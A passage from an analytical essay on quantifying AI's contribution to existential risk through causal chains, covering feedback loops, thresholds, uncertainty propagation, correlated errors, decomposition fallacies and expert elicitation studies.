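When a feedback loop is strong, the answer is very sensitive to the gain, g. A gain of 0.8 multiplies an effect by 5, 0.9 by 10 and 0.95 by 20, and no survey of polarization could reliably distinguish these gains. The effect can also take decades to build. If one trip around the loop takes a four-year election cycle, a loop with a gain of 0.9 needs about 24 years to produce half of its eventual effect. Multiplying a study's result by 1/(1 − g) can count the same feedback twice if the study already captured some of it. A comparison of countries over 20 years may already include much of the loop, while an experiment that changes feeds for a few weeks will miss most of it.

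A different difficulty arises when many small harms can together reach a threshold. Imagine ten harms, including AI feeds, that each put one unit of strain on a country's institutions. If the institutions fail once strain reaches ten units, removing any one harm prevents the failure. Each harm's contribution is then the entire effect, and the ten contributions add up to ten times what happened. With twelve such harms, removing one changes nothing, so each contribution is zero even though the twelve together cause the failure. Anyone deciding what to do about the harms would have to consider removing several at once.

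Not knowing where the threshold lies makes the arithmetic easier. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere over a wide range, as in the party ratings example, each unit of strain adds the same small chance of failure, so we can again add up what each harm contributes to the risk.

### The complex-systems objection

Some researchers think a chain is the wrong kind of model because it follows one cause at a time, and so misses harms that accumulate and failures that cascade from one part of society to another. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of this view in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*. They argue that research on global catastrophes has concentrated on hazards, such as asteroids and nuclear weapons, and neglected the vulnerability of the societies they strike. In March 2021, for example, one container ship blocked the Suez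 Canal, and the world lost billions of dollars in trade. The paper borrows an image of 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Estimating the risk for each ladder separately and multiplying would badly underestimate the chance of losing all 100.

The same can happen with the steps of a chain, because they may all be stronger at the same times. Suppose that the risk differences in the invented example are correct on average, but that the world is fragile only a fifth of the time. In normal times, polarization has no effect on breakdown, breakdown none on war, and war none on catastrophe. In fragile times, these three risk differences must then be five times their averages, or 0.15, 0.50 and 0.10. If AI's effect on polarization is the same in both periods,

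contribution = 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.15 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.000075

This is 75 in a million, 25 times the original answer. An analyst who multiplied the averages would miss it, but could find it by working through the chain separately for fragile times and normal times.

Kasirzadeh makes a stronger claim, that AI's many lesser harms themselves make the world fragile. This replaces the long chain with a short one, from AI to fragility to catastrophe. If AI raises the chance of a fragile world from 0.20 to 0.25, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.03 in a fragile world and 0.01 in a robust one, AI adds 0.05 × 0.02, or one in a thousand, to the risk of catastrophe. That is over 300 times the answer from the four-step chain. I would not dismiss it just for being larger, because a chain through war alone could leave out most of the danger. But the 0.02 covers everything that happens between a weakened society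 and a permanent catastrophe, and nobody has measured it.

A systems model therefore needs numbers too, and usually more of them. The six conditions in the running example have 15 possible arrows between them, or 30 if influence can run both ways within each pair. The modeller has to estimate the strength of every arrow that matters, the gain and speed of every loop, the distance to any threshold, the chance of a shock large enough to cross it, and the chance that people never recover. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) trace several routes from AI to catastrophe without estimating a probability, but still insist that each arrow needs its own argument. Kasirzadeh hopes that simulations will refine her hypothesis, but lists building and validating the models as future work.

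Even whether a feedback loop amplifies or dampens harm needs evidence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh includes only feedback that makes the risks worse, so her society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is slightly unfair, because she allows for temporary recoveries and for negative feedback that eventually fails to contain the damage. But she doesn't say how strong the opposition would have to be to prevent catastrophe. Protests, strikes, new laws and refusal to use a technology could all lower the loop gain, and a model that leaves them out will produce a collapse even if one is unlikely.

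Researchers who map a complex system to make decisions tend to return to chains and likelihoods. In *Appraising cascading systemic risks, ‘watchpoints’, and interventions*, Oliver, Doherty and colleagues (2025) recruited 36 experts to map threats to health in the United Kingdom from air pollution, disease and food insecurity. The team considers such risks too complex for probabilistic assessment, but the experts still drew 39 "risk cascades", most of them linear, and scored each for likelihood and impact. The team then used the scores to choose which cascades to study further. The method largely excluded risks that compound each other, which are the focus of the complex-systems objection. Unlike a single chain, the maps helped the experts see that 34 of the 49 measures proposed against disease would also protect the food supply.

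Thresholds are probably the hardest quantity to estimate, even in ecology and climate science, where researchers have worked on the problem for years. A system close to a tipping point often recovers more slowly from disturbances, so its fluctuations grow, and researchers look for this growth as an early warning. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026) offers a way to estimate a threshold's location from these fluctuations, but cautions that the accuracy of most existing estimates is unclear when data are scarce. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) reports that climate data are scarce and recommends looking for smaller past transitions to test the warnings on.

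*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) describes a problem with checking a warning against past collapses. A researcher who studies only lakes that collapsed cannot learn how many healthy lakes gave the same warning. Some sudden collapses also happen without a slow approach to a threshold, so there is nothing for a warning to detect. Warnings are harder to check for societies than for lakes, because there are fewer societies to compare and no agreed measure of how close one is to collapse.

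A claim about a threshold also needs a date. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) points out that nobody can really test a prediction that a system will tip at some unspecified time. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating harm deliberately has no units on its time axis, which is reasonable for explaining a hypothesis but gives an analyst nothing to check. Until someone supplies dates and strengths for accumulation and cascades, AI's contribution through them is unknown. It could be far larger than the product along a single chain, but complexity alone isn't evidence of that, because the connections that spread large shocks also help societies absorb small ones.

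## Carry the uncertainty through the chain

Every step in the invented example had a single value, such as the 0.03 by which polarization raised the chance of breakdown. Nobody knows a risk difference that precisely. A realistic estimate might be a range from 0.01 to 0.10, with 0.03 in the middle. People are bad at guessing the result of multiplying several such ranges.

### Multiply distributions

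Multiplying all the low ends together, and then all the high ends, gives a range that is far too wide if the errors are independent. With five steps whose ranges each span a factor of 10, the result spans a factor of 100,000. If each step's true value has a 5 percent chance of lying above its range, the chance that all five do is about one in 3 million.

A better method gives each step a probability distribution. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve, suits quantities that people can estimate only to within some factor. Suppose that each of the five ranges covers 90 percent of the probability. When independent quantities are multiplied, their logarithms add, and so do the variances of those logarithms. The width of the range, measured in powers of ten, therefore grows with the square root of the number of steps:

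width of the product's 90% range = √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = √5 ≈ 2.24 powers of ten

That is a factor of about 170. If the median is one in a million, meaning the truth is equally likely to be above or below that value, the range runs from about 0.08 to 13 in a million.

The mean is higher than the median, because the high values lie much further above it than the low values lie below. For a lognormal distribution,

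mean / median = exp(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. Here σ is 0.70 for each step, which makes the mean of one step 1.28 times its median. For the product of five steps the ratio is 1.28⁵, or about 3.4. The exact shape of the distribution matters little in this case. If the logarithm were equally likely to lie anywhere between two limits, the ratio would be 3.7.

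Few real estimates have such convenient shapes, so analysts usually multiply them by Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a random value for each step, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty in the product.

### When the errors go together

Independence between the errors in these estimates is a strong assumption. An analyst who underestimates the strength of political institutions will probably overestimate both the chance that polarization destroys a democracy and the chance that the new government starts a war. The estimates can be wrong in the same direction even if the effects are steady, unlike in the fragile times described earlier, when the steps themselves are stronger at the same time.

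The damage depends on the correlation between the errors, measured on the logarithms:

| Correlation between each pair of steps | Factor spanned by the product's 90% range | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 | 3.4 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 7,500 | 39 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 460 |

Even a weak correlation of 0.2 makes the range about six times as wide. Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together is correct only in the bottom row. The mean in that row is unreliable, however. With a median of one in a million, about a third of the mean comes from cases in which every risk difference is above 1, which is impossible.

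Current models of AI risk mostly ignore correlation between steps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, concludes that the usual assumption of independence is "rarely justified". It explains that modellers assume independence because they would otherwise have to estimate a correlation for every pair of parameters, and ten parameters have 45 pairs. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the probabilities of successive stages of a cyberattack and acknowledges that it neglects correlation between stages. A simple remedy is to run the calculation at two or three plausible correlations, as in the table, and see whether the decision changes.

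### Mean or median

Suppose that a policy would eliminate the chain's contribution to existential risk, and that it is worth its cost only if that contribution is at least 2 in a million. With independent errors, the median contribution is one in a million, which is below this threshold, but the mean is 3.4 in a million. Expected value favours adoption because the benefit is proportional to the risk removed, so large contributions count for more than small ones. Yet there is a two-in-three chance that the true contribution is below the threshold and the policy is a waste. The highest tenth of possible contributions supplies about 60 percent of the mean.

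Some people distrust the mean for this reason. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, estimates the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent, but warns that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. He prefers to report that the risk is more likely than not below 3 percent. That is useful, especially for deciding whether to fund research that would distinguish a dangerous world from a safe one. But people who have to choose before they know which world they live in still need the mean. If there is a 90 percent chance that the risk is 1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 50 percent, the median is 1 percent, but the right probability for a bet is the mean, 5.9 percent.

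When errors are independent, the product of the steps' means is the mean of their product, so an expected-value calculation can use a single number for each step if that number is a mean. Usually it isn't. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that experts asked for a central estimate tend to give the value they think most likely. In a lognormal distribution, the most likely value is lower than both the median and the mean. Multiplying the most likely values in the five-step case gives an answer 39 times too small.

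The best-known case of single numbers misleading people comes from astronomy. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why, with so many stars, nobody had seen signs of other civilizations. The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to the lifetime of a civilization. Most published estimates exceed 100, so the lack of signs looks like a paradox. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from treating highly uncertain factors as if they were known.

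"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" begins with a toy example in which the chance of a civilization arising at a star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to 0.1 gives a chance of one in a billion, or an average of 100 civilizations among 100 billion stars, and the probability of an empty galaxy is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Drawing the factors at random instead leaves the galaxy empty 21 percent of the time. The average is still 100 civilizations, but using single numbers leaves out the combinations in which several factors are low at once.

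Sandberg and colleagues use ranges that reflect the actual state of the science and get a mean of 27 million civilizations, a median of 0.32, and roughly an even chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy. The low values make an empty galaxy unsurprising, which is why they matter for Fermi's question. High values matter more in a decision about AI, because they account for most of the expected harm.

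### Doubt about direction

A lognormal quantity can't be negative, so none of the ranges above allows for a step that has the opposite effect, as when alarm about polarization strengthens the courts. The simplest way to include this possibility is to give each step a separate probability that its effect is in the claimed direction.

Take five steps that are each 80 percent likely to be harmful and 20 percent likely to be protective, with the same expected size in either case. If the doubts are independent, the whole chain is harmful whenever an even number of steps are reversed, since two reversals cancel:

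P(harmful) = (1 + (0.8 − 0.2)⁵)/2 ≈ 0.54

A 54 percent chance of harm is barely better than a coin toss, although someone who looked at any one step would call it probably harmful. Only 33 of the 54 percentage points come from cases in which all five steps work as claimed. In the other 21, the harm comes about differently, perhaps because feeds calm the public and a calmer public resists an autocrat less.

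The effect on the expected contribution is even larger. Each step keeps 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, of its expected size, so five steps keep 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. The mean falls from 3.4 to about 0.26 in a million, well below the original median.

These results depend heavily on how many steps are in doubt. If four directions are certain and the fifth is 80 percent likely to be harmful, the chain is 80 percent likely to be harmful and keeps 60 percent of its expected size. The results also depend on whether a reversed step would be as strong as a harmful one. If reversed steps were half as strong, the chain with all five directions in doubt would keep 17 percent of its expected size instead of 8 percent.

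### Find the step that matters most

The simplest test is to hold all steps but one at their medians, move the remaining step from the bottom of its range to the top, and record how much the final estimate changes. If the model only multiplies the steps together, the estimate changes by the same factor as the step, so the step with the largest ratio of top to bottom has the greatest effect. The test works for any model, but it doesn't show how much of the total uncertainty would remain if that step's value were known.

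Shares of log variance do show this. Square the width of each step's range in powers of ten, then divide by the sum of the squares. Here is an invented case with five independent steps of unequal width, whose product spans a factor of about 260:

| Factor spanned by the step's range | Share of log variance | Factor spanned by the product if this step were known exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 250 |
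| 3 | 4% | 230 |
| 5 | 8% | 200 |
| 10 | 17% | 160 |
| 100 | 69% | 22 |

A perfect study of the best-understood step would barely reduce the overall uncertainty here, even though that step probably has the most data and is the easiest to study further. The Drake equation is similar. Sandberg and colleagues set every factor except the fraction of planets with life to the most optimistic value in the literature and still found a 41 percent chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy.

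The shares are clear-cut only if the errors are independent. When errors are correlated, part of the variance comes from pairs of steps, and there is no unique way to divide it. Log variance also leaves out the sign of each effect, because a negative number has no logarithm. A step with a narrow range and a doubtful sign can therefore have a small share and still determine whether the chain is harmful, so each sign is worth checking separately.

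### An example from cybersecurity

Murray and colleagues carried uncertainty through nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. The chance of success depends on a chain of steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it.

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change each factor in ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. They gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values, then discussed their reasons and estimated again. The team fitted a distribution to each answer and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing all the factors in each run from one randomly chosen expert. An expert who is too pessimistic about one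 factor is often too pessimistic about the others, so this method keeps those errors together. It can't capture errors that all nine experts share. The mean loss was so far above the typical loss that it lay outside the middle half of the distribution.

Language models simulated the experts for the other eight scenarios. The AI of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios but lowered them for ransomware against large companies and for espionage by the most capable attackers. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead these attackers or slow them down. Expected losses also fell because the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than the estimates for attacks without AI, and a narrower range has a lower mean. Narrowing a lognormal range from a factor of 10 to a factor of 3 around the same median, for example, lowers the mean by 17 percent.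 An analyst comparing estimates with and without AI could therefore mistake a change in confidence for a change in risk.

To find which factors mattered most, the team measured how much fixing each one changed the distribution of total risk. All four contributed about equally, so no single study would have removed most of the uncertainty. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their method also suits cyberattacks better than the running example. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a companion paper by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), does not claim that the method applies to diffuse risks that depend on effects cascading over time.

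### When the model itself is wrong

Ranges around the steps allow for wrong numbers but not for a wrong chain. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|not A)·P(not A)

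Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is seriously flawed. If the argument is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate.

A flaw rate of one in a thousand isn't pessimistic. The safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory used an argument of about 30 steps to put the probability of one danger below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues calculate that a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of error overall, which is far larger than the estimated risk. The argument did have a flaw, which nobody noticed until the collider had been running for five years. It counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety,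 but anyone alive to check would find that the Earth had survived, however high the risk had been. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the odds of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that physicists have misunderstood something relevant must be far higher than that.

Models of politics are much less reliable than models of particles. Suppose that a chain gives a contribution of one in a million, but that there is a 10 percent chance that it omits something important, in which case AI feeds and chatbots add one in 10,000 on average. The expected contribution is then

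0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9 in a million

More than 90% of this comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, so better estimates of the five steps would hardly change it. A result of one in a million is therefore good evidence only that this chain, as modelled, adds little, and it can't show that AI's whole contribution is that small.

Model error also cannot show that the contribution is large. An estimate of a tiny probability can be far too low but only slightly too high, so allowing for mistakes raises it. A contribution, however, can be negative, and if the omitted effects were protective by the same amount, the answer would be −9.1 in a million. Ord and colleagues give the extreme example of dropping a pencil. No plausible mechanism connects the pencil to catastrophe, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two possibilities cancel. AI feeds could plausibly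 raise the risk through some mechanisms and lower it through others, and there is no reason to expect these effects to cancel exactly.

Testing the model on more common events can reduce this kind of error. A chain that implies twice as many democratic breakdowns as history records probably contains an error, whatever it implies about extinction. A second argument with a different structure also helps. If two arguments each have a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is only 1 percent. Models of politics often share data and assumptions, so the real gain would be smaller. Jackson and colleagues still recommend keeping several models, because differences between their results show which assumptions matter, and the same countermeasure may help most even in models with very different totals.

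## Estimate steps by expert judgement

Estimates for each step should be based on data where possible, but few steps in a long chain have enough. Nobody can run an experiment on great-power war, for example. Even steps with good data need judgement, because a study of 40 democracies gives an average effect, and somebody has to decide how closely the United States of the 2030s will resemble that average.

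*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay on forecasting, ranks subjects by how predictable they are. The weather is near the top because physics describes how it works. Elections are in the middle because no equation predicts them, but people have seen enough of them for an average of many forecasts to be useful. The social effects of new technologies are at the bottom because experts disagree about what causes what as well as about the probabilities. Much of the running example belongs at the bottom. According to the essay, specialists know far more than skilled generalist forecasters but seem to be worse at expressing it in numbers, so an expert's first answer may not reflect what the expert knows.

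The way an analyst splits up the question also affects the answer, and it can do so in either direction.

### When multiplying makes an event look too unlikely

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the editor of the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* summarizes the reasoning. Trump would have to survive six stages, which Silver called the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each, and

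0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016

By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at about 75 percent, while Silver's figures for the last two stages implied 25 percent. The original 2 percent may not have been foolish, since Trump's success surprised many people. Those last two figures are harder to defend, because a candidate who had passed the first four stages was almost certainly stronger than he had looked the summer before.

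In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses Silver's forecast to illustrate the general error of listing stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying these to get a tiny one. He argues that people estimate the later stages from how things look today instead of assuming that every earlier stage has happened. Even those who know to assume this rarely change their estimates as much as they would if they saw the earlier stages happen. People also forget that an event can happen without one of the stages. In Silver's case, Trump won so many delegates that the convention fight of the sixth stage never took place. And people avoid probabilities close to 1 for fear of overconfidence. If ten stages each have a true probability of 0.95, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.60, but an estimator who never goes above 0.80 will get at most 0.11.

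Simply adding up the candidates' chances would have exposed the problem. *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) points out that all 17 candidates faced similar hurdles. If each had a 1.6 percent chance of winning, the total would be only 27 percent, when it should be 100 percent because one of them had to win.

Silver later accepted part of the criticism. *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports his explanation that the percentages were "subjective odds", not the output of a statistical model. There was too little history to build a model, because the present nomination process dates only from 1972. Silver wrote in an essay, quoted in MetaFilter's *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), that 10 or 15 percent would have been appropriate, which is six to ten times the product of his stage percentages.

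Multiplying is not itself the mistake. The chain rule of probability,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) · P(B|A) · P(C|A and B)

is a theorem, and it gives the right answer if each factor takes full account of the ones before it. The programmer Jeff Kaufman defended himself on these grounds after Yudkowsky singled out his estimate of the odds that cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional on the earlier ones, that he had left out other routes because one was far likelier than the rest, and that he wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy.

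A comment posted with the exchange shows how hard it is to condition each step on the earlier ones. Kaufman's numbers implied about a 3 percent chance that freezing a person and keeping them frozen would go well. If it did, that might be because cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make the development of revival technology more likely. Kaufman would have had to make adjustments like this across some 30 steps.

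Yudkowsky's recommendation never to use this method is a good reason to use few steps and to compare the product of their probabilities with a direct estimate for the whole chain. But the recommendation goes too far for a causal chain, where there may be no other way to bring in the evidence.

Reluctance to give extreme probabilities will often raise the answer in the running example, because most of the true values are probably far below one half. In the invented figures, the chance of existential catastrophe is 0.03 with a great-power war and 0.01 without one. Someone uneasy about going below 0.05 might say 0.10 and 0.05, which increases the risk difference from 0.02 to 0.05.

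Experts also need to condition more carefully when they estimate a contribution. If the American government stopped obeying the courts, observers would learn that its leaders were more reckless than they had seemed, and would rightly raise their estimate of the chance of war. But that recklessness, like the recession in the earlier example, might cause both the breakdown and a war, so the risk difference shouldn't include the part of the increase that comes from learning how reckless the leaders are.

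### When details make an event look too likely

The probability that two things both happen cannot exceed the probability of either one. In experiments published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge the combination more likely than one of its parts, an error called the conjunction fallacy.

One of their experiments took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, where most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their estimates averaged 0.14 percent (geometric mean). The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. Their average was 0.47 percent, more than three times as high, even though this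 event could happen in fewer ways.

A fair objection to this experiment is that the groups consisted of different people, so no individual contradicted themselves, and the mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a serious danger that the first had overlooked. In that case the 0.14 percent was too low. Another of the experiments avoids this objection because each student saw both options side by side. Tversky and Kahneman told students about a man, "Mr. F.", picked at random from a health survey, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second option was chosen by 58 percent. When the age belonged to a different man, so that it no longer helped to explain the heart attack, the error rate fell to 29 percent.

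Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than how likely both are to happen, and that the easier judgement raises their estimate of the other. Confusing the two can cause a large error in evaluating a chain. In the invented example, the chance of great-power war after a democratic breakdown is 20 percent, but the chance of both is 0.0465 × 0.20, or about 0.9 percent.

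*Burdensome Details* suggests challenging every detail in a story about the future. If the story includes an arms race with China, the reader should ask, "How do you know it will be China?" A reader of Kasirzadeh's scenario might ask why the cyberattack takes down power grids on exactly three continents.

Splitting an event into alternative routes can inflate an estimate too, an effect known as unpacking. An analyst who puts the chance of a great-power war at 10 percent might, when asked about each route separately, give 5 percent to a war over Taiwan, 4 percent to one in the Baltic, 3 percent to a collision at sea that escalates, and 4 percent to all other causes, for a total of 16 percent. Part of the increase may be a real correction, because the analyst didn't think of every route when answering the general question. But the total also depends on how many routes the analyst lists and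 how vividly they are described. Since adding stages tends to lower an estimate and adding routes tends to raise it, an analyst who does both can arrive at almost any number.

### What tests of decomposition found

Good Judgment's *Inside a Superforecaster's Toolbox* advises people to start on a hard question by splitting it into parts. It says this is what superforecasters do, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Experiments support the advice for some kinds of questions.

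In an early test reported in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, researchers randomly gave 151 people a problem either whole or in parts. One problem was to estimate how many packs of Polaroid film Americans used in 1970. People who worked from the parts did better, especially on subjects they knew little about. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) reanalysed 15 problems from two published studies. Decomposition improved accuracy on the nine problems whose answers were extreme and uncertain, but not on the other six. In their own experiments, with 280 people and 10 problems, it also improved estimates of extreme and uncertain quantities. *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (2016) reports that decomposition reduced error by an average of 35 percent across nine comparisons.

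Estimating a quantity of film is rather different from estimating the probability of a war. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* is more relevant because it tested probability estimates. In two experiments, graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, either by giving a probability directly or by giving probabilities conditional on a related event, which the researchers then combined. The combined answers were more accurate, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire. But the answers to general-knowledge questions are already known, unlike the outcomes of future events. For forecasts of yes-or-no events, *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* finds hardly any research on whether multiplying probabilities helps, although many published forecasts rely on this method.

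AI's contribution to existential risk is an extreme and uncertain quantity, which is a reason to split it up. However, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplying estimates is especially sensitive to correlated errors, which are likely in a chain of political judgements. No one can look up the true contribution afterwards either, as the researchers could with film. Part of the case for decomposition here is that it also shows where two people disagree.

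### Eleven experts on climate and conflict

Expert elicitation is a structured way to get probability estimates, and the reasons for them, from specialists. The best model for the running example comes from research on climate change and war, the field that produced the dispute over Syria. For *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (2019), Mach, Kraan and colleagues considered about 65 scholars and recorded what each had previously concluded. They invited 12 who differed in discipline and opinion, and 11 accepted, including Marshall Burke and Halvard Buhaug, who had argued in print over whether warming causes civil wars in Africa.

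Each expert read a briefing book of relevant research and then sat for an interview of six to eight hours. The interviewers asked about extreme possibilities before best guesses, so that the experts would not fix on one number too early. They also asked the experts to explain how they might be wrong. The group then met for two days to discuss the disagreements, and each expert could revise their estimates afterwards.

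The experts' best estimates of how much of the risk of armed conflict within countries climate had influenced over the past century ranged from 3 to 20 percent. Every expert's range included 10 percent. They ranked 16 causes of conflict and put four well above climate: low socioeconomic development, weak states, inequality between groups, and a recent history of violence. They ranked climate's influence as the most uncertain of the 16. On average, they estimated that climate had substantially raised the risk in 5 percent of conflicts so far. They gave a 13 percent probability that it would substantially raise the risk if the world warmed by about 2°C, and 26 percent at about 4°C, assuming societies otherwise stayed as they are. Individual answers for 4°C ranged from 10 to 50 percent.

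The experts also judged the intermediate steps, though with low confidence. They thought climate had the most effect on economic shocks and on countries' dependence on natural resources, but ranked both much lower as causes of conflict. They judged the strongest causes, such as weak states, to be less sensitive to climate. Readers of a story can easily miss this mismatch, which makes the product of the steps along each path smaller than climate's effect on some causes, or the importance of others, would suggest. Polarization could turn out the same way if AI feeds mainly affect a kind of hostility that seldom leads to violence.

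These figures can't be used directly in a causal chain. "Influenced" is weaker than "caused", because drought can influence a conflict that would have happened anyway. Mach and colleagues also define risk as probability multiplied by consequences, so the 3 to 20 percent includes wars that climate made deadlier but not more likely. Estimating a risk difference would require asking separately how often wars would start in a stable climate. The panel also excluded wars between states, on the grounds that different kinds of violence have different causes.

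Two of the panel's members write in *In Search of Consensus on Climate-Conflict Links* (New Security Beat) that the results depend heavily on who is on the panel, and that voices from the Global South were notably absent. But the process got scholars who had spent years attacking each other's findings to agree on a good deal, which their exchanges in journals had not done.

### Seventy-five questions about extinction

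Elicitation can also help to decide which questions are worth asking. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports a method for this that researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute tested between 2022 and 2023. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left alive) by 2100. Then they asked which earlier events would most change that estimate, usually at three dates along a path to extinction.

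Most of the interviewees' suggestions were too vague to forecast, so a team of writers turned them into 75 questions with exact conditions. One question asks whether AI systems will seriously restrict people's rights by 2030. The answer is yes if, for example, they prevent at least 5 percent of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. A definition of democratic breakdown needs to be about as precise as this.

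Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event, and the probability of extinction with and without it. From these figures the team calculated how informative each question was. One such measure, which *The promise of conditional forecasting* sets out, is the mutual information between the event C and the final outcome U:

information = Σ P(U, C) · log[P(U, C) / (P(U) · P(C))]

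The sum covers the four combinations of U and C happening or not happening. If C has no bearing on U, every logarithm is zero. Dividing the sum by the information that would settle U completely gives the share of the uncertainty about U that the question resolves on average. Suppose that a forecaster puts extinction at 1 percent. If an event has a one-in-10 chance of happening and would raise that estimate to 5 percent, learning whether it happens resolves about 9 percent of the uncertainty on average. For an event that has a one-in-1,000 chance and would raise the estimate to 50 percent, the share is about 3 percent.

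The best of the new questions asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. Knowing the answer would resolve 6.3 percent of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average, compared with 0.28 percent for the best of ten popular questions from existing forecasting websites. Among questions that will have an answer by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Even 6.3 percent is small, which suggests that any single finding would probably do little to settle an argument about extinction.

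The individual forecasts deserve little weight. Only eight superforecasters took part, and they spent no more than a minute on each question. The study found most of its experts through personal recommendations, and 13 of the 21 put the chance of extinction above 10 percent. The experts differed from the more sceptical superforecasters in profession and forecasting skill as well as in opinion, so the study can't show what explains their disagreement.

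The main limitation for causal chains is that the researchers did not require the links to be causal. A reader of the institute's summary was surprised that the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems seriously restricted people's rights by 2030 than if they did not. The reader thought such an event might frighten governments into reducing the danger. Both effects could be real, because the event would be a sign that AI was dangerous and also a reason to act. The institute replied that only four to six experts had forecast each event. In another of its studies, a group with many of the same people said they would lower their estimate of the risk if AI caused escalating disasters, mostly because they expected society to respond. Experts can therefore give opposite answers depending on whether they are asked if an event is a warning sign or what its effects would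 be.

### 272 experts on 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger elicitation, a Delphi survey of 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, run between September and November 2025. The experts gave ratings and reasons in each of three rounds, and in the later rounds they could revise their answers after seeing the other experts' anonymous answers. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

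The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome if organizations and governments took no further measures against AI's dangers. False or misleading information, the risk closest to the start of the running example, got 12.8 percent. That number can't be used in a chain because of several features of the survey.

The threshold for "catastrophic" is low. More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale damage to democratic norms would qualify. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, far short of an existential catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already do more damage than that every year. They report that forecasting tournaments with a stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced probabilities of 0.01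 to 0.35 percent by 2030. The stricter threshold is not the only reason these probabilities are lower. Experts on a danger also often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

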